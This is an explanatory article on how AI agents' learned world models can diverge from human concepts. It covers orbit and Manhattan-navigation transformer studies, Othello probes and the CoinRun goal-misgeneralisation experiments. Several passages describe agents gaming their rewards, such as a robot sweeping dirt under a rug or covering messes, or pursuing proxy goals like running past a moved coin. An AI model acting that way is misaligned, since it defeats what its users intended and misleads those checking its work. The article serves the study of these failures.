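# How an AI agent's learned world model can differ from human understanding, and how the difference leads to misaligned behaviour

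## Agents, learned world models and human concepts

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. A chess program is one, and so is a language model that books flights or edits code. Most competent agents have some internal means of predicting what will happen next, including the effects of their own actions, and researchers call this a world model. People have something similar. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms survive by holding "working models" of the physical world in their minds, which let them try out an action before taking it.

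Today's agents mostly get their world models from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers to improve the system's predictions or score. Ordinary training doesn't require the resulting model to use the same concepts as people. People set goals in human terms, such as "clean", "safe" or "correct", but an agent can choose actions using only what its own model contains. It may so end up competently pursuing a goal that matches the human one in familiar situations but differs from it in others.

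### The parts of an agent

Suppose a family buys a robot and tells it to keep the floor clean. This example is similar to the fictional office-cleaning robot that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used to illustrate how AI systems cause accidents. The formal terms for describing such a robot are fairly settled, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives a recent version of them.

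The *state* is the full condition of the house at a given moment, including any crumbs behind the sofa. The robot never has access to all of it. It receives an *observation*, such as a camera image and a signal from its bumper. It then takes an *action*, such as turning or lowering its brush. The action and the current state together determine the probability of each possible next state. The *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each situation. In Zhu's notation it is π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the task g and the history h of everything the robot has observed and done so far. The *reward* is the numerical signal that training is designed to increase. For this robot, it might be one point for each square metre of floor on which its camera detects no dirt.

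Reward and goal are easy to confuse. The intended goal is the outcome the family wants, a clean floor. The reward is the designers' attempt to score that outcome. The goal a trained robot pursues may match neither.

The camera does not show what is behind the sofa, so the robot's world model has to infer it. A quantity that a world model infers rather than observes directly is called a *latent variable*. In Zhu's account, an encoder, usually a neural network, turns the history into a list of numbers z, and a second component predicts the next z from the current one and a proposed action. The robot can compare plans before it moves by applying the second component repeatedly to predict where each plan leads.

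Researchers have not agreed on what a world model is or what it should predict, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026). *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how its generated frames look, while someone working in reinforcement learning (training by reward) may judge it by whether it improves performance on the task. In the broad sense, a world model is whatever inside an agent lets it predict what will happen, whether or not an engineer built it as a separate component.

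### Written models and trained models

According to the history in *Business World Model* (2026), early AI planning programs relied on world models that people wrote by hand, and researchers began to propose learned ones only towards the end of the twentieth century. A hand-written model for the cleaning robot might be a grid in which each square has a variable called "dirty", which is true or false. A rule sets it to false whenever the brush passes over the square. The model is crude, and it would be wrong about spilled honey, which can remain after the brush has passed. But the programmer named every variable and knows what each one stands for, and when the robot misbehaves, someone can open the file and find the faulty rule.

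The designers of a trained model choose the network's layout, the data and the score, but training determines how z represents the world. Nobody decides that the fortieth number in z will stand for dirt, and perhaps no single number does. Zhu warns against confusing z with the true state, because the two need not correspond one to one. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes agents built on language models as holding facts about the world implicitly in the network's weights, whereas a knowledge graph (an explicit database of facts and their relations) would list them for inspection.

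A world model's *ontology* is the set of things, properties and states it uses to describe the world. The grid's ontology contains only squares, dirt and the robot's position, while the family's includes rugs, stains, heirlooms and guests who arrive at seven. An agent can have more than one ontology, just as a physicist can think of a table as furniture or as atoms. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* makes this point and adds that researchers have no clear idea how to load a chosen ontology into an AI. An *ontology mismatch* occurs when one party's ontology has no simple counterpart for a concept in the other's.

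### Three ways a machine's model can differ

The mildest difference is a wrong fact. For example, a robot's map may still show a rug by the window after someone has moved it to the door. The robot has the same concept of a rug as the family and is wrong only about where this one is, so it can correct its map by looking at the room again.

A missing or merged concept is harder to repair. Suppose the robot's model has a single latent variable that rises with the amount of dirt in view. The family distinguishes a swept floor from one with the dirt pushed under the rug, but the model gives both the same value. New observations will update that value without splitting the variable in two. Sometimes a missing concept can be detected through the contradictions it causes. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) defines its title term as a contradiction that arises when an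 unobserved concept creates relationships among known concepts that the existing ontology cannot make consistent. If ants keep gathering on floors that the robot's model classes as clean, the model cannot reconcile "clean" with "attracts ants" until it gains a concept like "hidden dirt".

An AI agent can also have a concept that people lack. The best-documented case is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for directions that accounted for its plans. They kept the directions that carried information absent from human games and helped a second AI system learn, then turned these into puzzles for four top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture on the h-file with the rook,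 but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 to regroup on the other wing. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters got better at finding such moves.

So people may be able to learn concepts they lack. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because there were only four players and the filter for teachability had already removed the concepts that would have been hardest to teach.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* speculates that such concepts will appear in fundamental physics, mathematics and specialised domains. It considers them unlikely for everyday perceptual categories, since there may be no better way to tell dogs from other things than by the features people already use. "Clean" is hard to classify this way. People can see dirt, but whether a floor is clean enough depends on what the household cares about, and the essay acknowledges that human needs shape many human concepts.

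### Why training permits the difference

Training compares a system's outputs with a target, and many different internal models can produce nearly the same outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for a family of models that includes standard image classifiers and language models that predict the next word, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*. Such a model turns each input x into a vector f(x) and each possible answer y into a vector g(y), and gives y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). If two of these models have exactly the same output probabilities, then under a mild condition a linear transformation converts one's vectors into the other's. This is not guaranteed when the probabilities are only nearly the same.

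The proof constructs two models. In the first, each input's vector points most nearly towards the vector of its favoured answer. The second is made by shuffling the answer vectors and moving each cluster of inputs along with its answer. Lengthening the answer vectors in both models makes them almost certain of the same answers, so the statistical distance between their outputs (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) shrinks towards zero, while their internal layouts remain as different as they were at the start. Nielsen and colleagues also found substantially different internal representations in some real networks that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

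Other results, however, suggest that networks can learn similar internal representations. In the same paper's synthetic experiments, wider networks were more alike. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) looks for stricter measures of output similarity that do imply similar internals. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that training nearly determines even the inner layers of many networks, up to changes such as rotation, under a condition that is difficult to test in practice. But these theorems compare networks with each other, not with people, so two cleaning robots could have identical models and both lack the idea of dirt under a rug.

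*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw effectively the same picture of a skull. One evolved on a website where visitors bred images they liked, and the researchers trained the other by the usual method to copy the result. Inside the evolved network, separate parts correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth, and changing a single connection can open or close the mouth. In the trained copy, the left-right symmetry of the face appears only at the final layer, and changing a connection distorts the image in meaningless ways. The comparison shows that a network can draw a mouth perfectly without any part of it corresponding to the mouth. However, each of these networks draws only one picture, and whether large models are as disorganised inside remains a hypothesis.

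A learner chooses among the models that fit its data according to its *inductive bias*, its tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another. The choice may have no visible effect until there is a *distribution shift*, a change between the situations seen in training and those met later. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to clean in an office and then starts work on a factory floor. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the related point that two representations can match on all the observed data but imply different results if someone intervened, so the difference can go unnoticed until someone does.

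The score is the other half of the explanation, because training need not preserve a distinction that doesn't affect the score. Zhu calls a latent representation *control-sufficient* if an agent using it can earn as much reward as one with the full history. If the reward counts only visible dirt, and what lies under the rug never affects what later becomes visible, a model with no variable for hidden dirt is control-sufficient. Training a model to predict doesn't automatically preserve the missing distinctions either. In Zhu's extreme case, an encoder turns every history into the same constant, so its next value is perfectly predictable but tells the agent nothing. The Shanghai team defines a world model as a compression made with finite computing resources, so some loss is unavoidable whatever the training target.

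### Misaligned behaviour and incompetence

*Misaligned behaviour* is capable action toward an outcome other than the intended one, such as a robot quickly and neatly sweeping all the dirt under the rug. A robot that falls down the stairs has failed, but its behaviour isn't misaligned in this sense because it wasn't pursuing the wrong outcome. The word "aligned" is also used in other ways. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies one common usage in which an AI is aligned if it reliably does the tasks people give it. Under that usage, the fall is an alignment failure too.

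Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same task and split their error into bias and variance (error = bias² + variance). Bias is error that repeats across runs, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is error that changes from run to run. In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and other models from 2025, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer a model reasoned or acted. On that evidence, many failures on long tasks come from inconsistent behaviour, which a theory about mistaken goals or concepts is poorly suited to explain.

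A biased system can still have the right goal. For example, a robot with the right goal but an outdated map will miss the same corner every day. Amodei and colleagues distinguish a wrong objective from a correct objective pursued with poor training data or too weak a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) instead classifies harm by its source. Harm counts as misalignment if its cause lies in the system or its training, and as a mistake if the cause lies in circumstances the system had no information about, as when an AI tells a joke about death to a user who is at a funeral. By that test, the rug that someone moved overnight leads to a mistake, while the missing concept of hidden dirt leads to misalignment because it comes from a flawed reward.

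### From a different model to a bad action

The suspicion that ontology mismatch is dangerous rests on the claim that an agent's world model differs from the human one, that its goal is expressed in the terms of its own model, and that its actions therefore miss what people wanted.

Zhu's account of planning shows how a gap in a robot's learned representation can lead to misaligned behaviour. Designers use an encoder to turn a desired outcome, say a photograph of a spotless floor, into a target z_g. The robot then searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted end point is closest to z_g. If the encoder gives the same z to a swept floor and to a floor with dirt under the rug, sweeping up the dirt and hiding it both end at distance zero from the target. If hiding the dirt uses less time or battery, even a small penalty for using more will make the robot hide it. The robot plans correctly,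 but its target omits the distinction the family cared about.

Each link between a learned world model and misaligned behaviour can fail. The model may not differ from human understanding in a way that matters, since training may well produce a usable equivalent of an everyday concept. The agent's goal may not be expressed in the model's terms. A robot that imitates recordings of human cleaners may not represent a goal at all, even if it has some world model, as theorems suggest sufficiently capable agents must. The agent's actions may also be fine despite the difference. A robot that tracks dirt by a feature of reflected light that no human language has a word for can still leave the floor clean.

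An agent can also behave badly when its world model is accurate. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes and covers the messes with material it cannot see through. Such a robot might have an excellent model of what is under the cover. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a house in which cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3. The kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together, so a simplified reward that ranks those two above the kitchen leads the robot to clean the wrong rooms, however accurate its model of the house. Where an experiment allows it, researchers can distinguish these cases from failures caused by the world model by correcting the model, leaving the goal and the reward unchanged, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently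 pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training, needs the same check, because an agent can represent the intended outcome accurately and still pursue something else.

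## Accurate predictions from a wrong model of orbits and streets

A learned world model is easiest to check in a domain that people already understand, such as the motion of the planets. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict its position. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from laws of motion and gravity that also explained many things besides orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's laws.

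### Orbits without gravity

The network was a transformer, the design used in today's language models. It learns to predict the next item in a sequence. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded each one as a list of positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that the network could pick the next position much as a language model picks the next word.

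The network's predictions were almost perfect on solar systems that weren't in its training data (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). Its average squared error a hundred steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from guessing that the planet stays where it is.

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The state of the system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network's world model contained this state, it should need only a few examples to learn to calculate the force. To test this, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network, training it further on the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

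They then ran a larger test on 10,000 simulated systems, using the strength of the force but not its direction. A planet's mass can hardly be inferred from its orbit, but the training set included two points with known forces from each test orbit, so only the distance was left to vary. They analysed the network's answers with symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula that fits the data. Five samples of solar systems produced five different laws of gravity. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on the distance or the star's mass. In a simpler variant with two bodies of similar mass, the formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

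Symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, so the cosines need not correspond to anything inside the network. But the formulas do show that the network's answers don't follow Newton's law. The data were sufficient to find the law. When the researchers gave the true state to a very simple method, which predicts from the two most similar known cases, symbolic regression recovered Newton's formula from its predictions for all five samples.

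Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without telling the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and a network could fail to learn it for reasons unrelated to its world model. The main contribution of the orbit study is a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. A network that has learned the true states should extend a small set of examples according to those states. The test works like this:

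1. Choose a candidate world model, which specifies the state that each input leads to.
2. Invent a small dataset by giving each state a label, 0 or 1, at random.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on inputs with these labels.
4. Record the labels it predicts for new inputs.
5. Repeat with many invented datasets (the study used 100) and compare the predictions.

The R-IB score measures whether the network *respects* states, and is the probability that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction. The D-IB score measures whether it *distinguishes* states, and is the probability that two inputs in different states get different predictions.

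For example, suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line with two positions, and each input is a list of moves. Inputs *a* ("stay") and *b* ("right, left") both leave the counter at position 1. Inputs *c* ("right") and *d* ("stay, right") both leave it at position 2. The table compares a network that generalises by position with one that generalises by whether the counter has ever moved right.

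| Labels of positions 1 and 2 | Predictions for *a, b, c, d* by position | Predictions for *a, b, c, d* by "has moved right" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The network that goes by position always gives *a* and *b* the same answer, and *c* and *d* the same answer, so its R-IB is 1. Its D-IB is 0.5, the highest possible here, because half of the datasets give both positions the same label. The other network gives *a* and *b* different answers in two of the four rows, so its R-IB is 6/8, or 0.75. It also treats *b* as if it were at position 2, so pairs of inputs from different positions get the same answer in 12 cases out of 16, and its D-IB is only 0.25. Both scores are necessary, because a network that gave every input the same answer would have a perfect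 R-IB but a D-IB of zero. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

A solar system's state varies continuously, so for orbits the researchers measured how similar the network's predictions were instead of whether they matched. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

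### Lines and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues also tried the probe on longer lines, which they call lattices. With five positions, every network's top predicted move was always legal, but the transformer's R-IB was 0.48 and its D-IB 0.68. An LSTM, an older design that reads one item at a time and updates a running memory, scored higher, at 0.78 and 0.92. Scores fell as the researchers added positions.

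In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's discs that they enclose. The transformer's top move was legal 99.9% of the time, but the model scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A transformer of the same design with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training the network to predict moves therefore did not make it more likely to generalise by the board, and made it more likely to treat different boards alike.

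The networks seem to generalise partly according to which moves are legal. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and the transformer distinguished such pairs less well (0.46) than pairs with different legal moves (0.63). When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Training to predict the next move did little to make the networks keep such details, just as the cleaning robot's reward did little to make it represent hidden dirt.

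The networks had still learned a good deal about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer trained from scratch.

Other researchers had already found that such networks represent the board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves, without telling it the rules or the layout of the board, and found that its internal activity tracked the position of the discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that a linear formula can recover the position from that activity. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its representation of the board and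 then using it to predict legal moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard found that seven language models all learned the board's layout, with up to 99% accuracy.

These findings are compatible with the poor probe scores. A network could use the board to find legal moves and still generalise by legal moves when fine-tuned on a new task. Vafa and colleagues add that several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activity. In Othello, for instance, a readout of the standard board gives different results from a readout of a board that is inverted depending on whose turn it is. Finding one readable description therefore doesn't show which one the network relies on.

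### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

A network might have learned some physics and then lost it during the test. To check this, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026). They froze the trained network so that it could not change, and fitted a linear formula to predict the force from its internal activity. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the formula's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning.

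Fine-tuning had weakened the network's encoding of speed and of distance from the star, but not its encoding of mass. Without an encoding of distance, a network can't produce an inverse-square law. Internò and colleagues attribute the weakening to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

This is a serious objection to the five strange formulas. The simple method that recovered Newton's law was not a neural network, so its success doesn't show that fine-tuning would preserve a law that a network already contained. But the frozen network didn't contain a clean version of Newton's law. Symbolic regression on the linear readout gave a 1/r² term plus a leftover function of distance and the star's mass, whereas the real law multiplies the masses. A correlation of 0.91 also doesn't show that the network uses force to predict orbits.

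In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict simpler simulated orbits. They found that three choices in the network's design determined whether it learned something like Kepler's description or something like Newton's.

One was how to represent positions. With 7,000 separate bins, an untrained network has to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the network from the orbit study and found that it had learned the order of the bins only roughly (R² of about 0.86). In its internal representation, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. The force depends on distance, so it is hard to calculate from imprecise positions. Using fewer bins helped, and so did giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

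With ordinary numbers, small errors also built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for errors.

The last choice was how many past positions the network could use. With 100, its activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two, it encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two successive positions give a planet's current position and velocity, and under Newton's laws earlier positions add nothing to the prediction.

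The networks with the longer history made better long-range predictions, so someone who selected networks by accuracy alone would pick the ones that fit ellipses. These networks also make the result from the frozen network harder to interpret, because a linear formula can recover the force fairly well from a network that mainly represents ellipses.

Liu and colleagues solved an easier problem than the original one, because all their planets orbit a star of the same mass. With stars of different, unknown masses, as in the orbit study, the network would need at least three positions instead of two to calculate how strongly the star bends the planet's path. The researchers also already knew Newton's laws when they chose to use two positions, and they acknowledge that they had to know which quantities to look for.

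### Directions through Manhattan

In an earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues asked a similar question about a city. They turned taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences consisting of an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southeast", and trained transformers to predict the next direction. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the transformers never saw it. One learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

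All three networks gave valid directions for 96% to 99% of new trips. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

The researchers use a variant of Connect 4 to show why a high rate of legal moves proves little. In this variant, the columns are 1,000 discs high and the game continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

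They therefore used a stricter test called *sequence compression*. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both, and the test checks whether the network treats them that way. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of a possible 1, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The researchers also reconstructed a map from 6,400 routes generated by the random-walk network, adding a false street only where the real ones couldn't explain a turn. The map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. When the researchers instead put random errors into correct routes, at the same rate as the network's errors, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

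They then added detours. At each turn, the test had some probability of replacing the network's choice with another legal direction, but always left a valid path to the destination. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid when the replacement was random.

| Training data | No detours | 1% per turn | 10% per turn | 50% per turn | 75% per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
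| Shortest routes with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1% of streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. The published test instead gave each turn a 1% chance of a detour, without closing any streets. The average training sequence for shortest routes had about 40 items, so roughly a third of trips would include at least one detour. About the same share of trips failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the network fail.

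The detours change a constraint. The city and the destination stay the same, but the network can no longer follow the route it would have chosen. Someone with a map would plan a new route from wherever the detour left them. A network trained only on shortest routes has seen very few examples of how to continue from a bad position, while one trained on random walks has seen many.

The same pattern appeared in Othello. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of moves with other legal ones at random, a network trained on championship games produced a fully legal game only 5% of the time. A network trained on randomly generated games did so 97% of the time. Championship players avoid most bad positions, so their games contain little information about how to continue from one.

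### A good map and a lost taxi

In Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, Vafa said the network was "essentially reconstructing the map every time you take a turn". Later work contradicts this for the random-walk network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside that network. At 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the network's activity at least 90% of the time.

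They also showed that the network uses this map. In 200 trials, they edited the network's activity to move the taxi's represented position to a different intersection next to the destination. The network then chose the right direction from the new intersection in 93% of trials, which it never did without the edit.

Most of the errors happen because the network loses track of the taxi's position. It represents over 4,500 intersections in a limited number of dimensions, so their patterns of activity overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may choose a direction that is legal only there. This happens mainly when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination. The routes used to reconstruct the impossible map had a median distance of 32 moves from origin to destination, whereas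 training rides started 9 moves from their destination.

The network also tends to use similar patterns for intersections with the same legal directions. In the orbit study, grouping states by legal moves looked like a substitute for a proper world model. Beckmann and colleagues found that a network can group intersections this way and still have an accurate map. They also found that the grouping leads to fewer illegal moves when the network mistakes one intersection for another, because a direction that is legal at the mistaken intersection is often legal at the true one.

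So the impossible map is poor evidence about what this network had learned. But by the same test, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position at only 12.7% of intersections for the network trained on plain shortest routes, and at 17.1% for the one trained with simulated traffic. These two networks also failed almost completely on detours.

To correct the random-walk network's estimate of its position, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened its signal for the true intersection after every move. They left the rest of the network unchanged. In the hardest detour test, the share of successful trips rose from 63% to 72%. Errors in tracking position therefore caused some of the failures, but 28% of trips still failed after the correction.

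In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next item, which encourages it to keep a compact summary of the current state. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small networks trained on random walks, one with this method and one without. They could read 95% of street connections from the network trained with it, compared with 82% from the other. Success under detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%, a much smaller difference than the choice of training routes made.

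### Wrong turns and wrong goals

None of these failures is misaligned behaviour. The orbit network only makes predictions and doesn't pursue an outcome. The taxi networks are closer to agents, since they choose directions towards a destination. Beckmann and colleagues found a "goal compass" in the random-walk network, a pattern of activity that encodes the direction of the destination. When they fixed it to point north or south, the taxi went that way. But the destination is part of the input, and the typical failure is turning into a nonexistent street, which is incompetence. A misaligned taxi would navigate correctly to the wrong place, for instance to the nearest hotel because every training ride had ended at one.

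A flawed model could still contribute to misalignment if someone built a planner on top of it. MuZero, a game-playing program, plans with a model it has learned. If a similar program for Othello had a model that tracked only the legal moves and not the discs, it could not represent the object of the game, which is to finish with the most discs. Its designers or its training would have to give it some other target, such as having as many legal moves as possible. It might then pursue that target very skilfully and lose the game.

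## The CoinRun agent that ran on after the coin was moved

The standard example of an agent navigating skilfully to the wrong place comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, jumps over pits and enemies, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level.

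### Training and test

The agent was a neural network that took the screen image as input and chose the next move. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched what the designers wanted. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. Because the levels differed, the agent had to learn to deal with obstacles in general rather than memorise a few sequences of moves. But the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

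For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still got past the enemies and pits, but it generally ignored the coin.

The agent's exact failure rate is hard to determine, because an agent that only runs right will hit many coins by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 new levels. The trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that only moved right, jumping at random, collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in view behind the agent. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent missed the coin less often than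 this baseline implied, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat.

They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of the levels made the agents far more likely to go for it in the test, and moving it in a larger share helped further.

### One agent with two proxies

During training, an agent could earn the full reward by going to the coin, by going to the wall or by always moving right. A goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere is called a *proxy*. Langosco and colleagues tried to find out which proxy the agent had learned by looking separately at its *actor*, which chooses the moves, and its *critic*, which estimates the reward the agent can expect from its current situation. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor.

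The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

Next, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic had learned to value the place where the coin had stood in training, so its estimate was highest just to the left of the wall. If the actor had followed the critic, it would have stopped there or turned back. But the actor had learned to move right, and it went through the wall and kept going all 114 times it got that far.

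The critic predicts future reward, and its prediction was wrong once the coin was no longer at the wall. But this error can't directly explain why the agent ran on through the wall, because the actor didn't follow the critic. Langosco and colleagues note that such a gap between actor and critic could produce the wrong behaviour even if the critic's estimates were correct.

### Two rewards with the same best policy

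Armstrong and colleagues give a compact definition of goal misgeneralisation. Let R be the intended reward and R′ some other reward. Write π_R for the policy that earns the most R, and π_R′ for the policy that earns the most R′. An agent with policy π misgeneralises its goal if there is an R′ such that:

- in the training environments, π ≈ π_R′ ≈ π_R
- in the later environments, π ≈ π_R′, but π_R is different

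In CoinRun, R rewards reaching the coin and R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end. Since both rewards have the same best policy in training, more practice on the same levels does not favour R over R′. The definition also separates this failure from reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on a flawed reward, because the CoinRun agent scored badly on a correct reward after the coin was moved.

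An agent that fails in new surroundings may just be incompetent, so the definition needs a way to exclude incompetence. Langosco and colleagues compared the explanation that the agent was heading for some goal with the explanation that it was reacting to its immediate surroundings by a fixed rule. In a small grid, they constructed one path that led efficiently to the goal's old position and another that mostly wandered at random. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that the efficient path came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for the wandering path. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

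*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition that also covers systems trained without a reward. It requires the system to be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that it would need at most a little further training to perform the task well. It doesn't require the system to contain anything that represents a goal.

In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent on a grid earns a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. The agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. It then played for 200 steps. Trained agents often made shields useless by destroying all the monsters partway through, but this one kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained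 in episodes of 100 steps had experienced a world without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

In another example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that it doesn't know. During training, a second player visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a player that always used a wrong order. The agent followed that one too and kept losing points, although its inputs included a record of its points. Other researchers had built this agent for a different purpose, so it wasn't designed to fail.

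These descriptions treat the agents as if they had goals, which may seem unjustified for small networks. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how consistent such behaviour is. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then had them choose between pairs of objects, many of them new to the agents. They scored every object for each agent and predicted that the agent would choose the one with the higher score. The predictions were right for about 90% of the pairs set aside for testing. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, even though training had done nothing to make them so.

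It is harder to predict which feature an agent will pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more.

### Did the network represent the coin?

The CoinRun agent may have had no separate concept of a coin, only a merged one such as "the end of the level". Or it may have represented the coin separately but not pursued it. Its behaviour fits both explanations, so researchers have looked inside such networks.

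In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues examined a network trained on ordinary CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. They found a pattern of activity in one of its middle layers that responded to coins and raised the network's estimate of its chance of completing the level. The network once mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and its estimate rose from 95% to 98%.

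This can be reconciled with the later finding that the coin made no difference to the critic. The two networks were different, and the false coin happened to be next to a wall, where real coins stood in training. A network that had learned to detect "a coin by a wall" would fit both results. Tests of Hilton and colleagues' network with the coin moved, in a slightly different version of the game, also support this explanation. The network ran past the coin unless it happened to hit it, and the patterns that responded to coins there also responded to other things, such as circular saws. So the evidence for a separate concept of a coin is weak.

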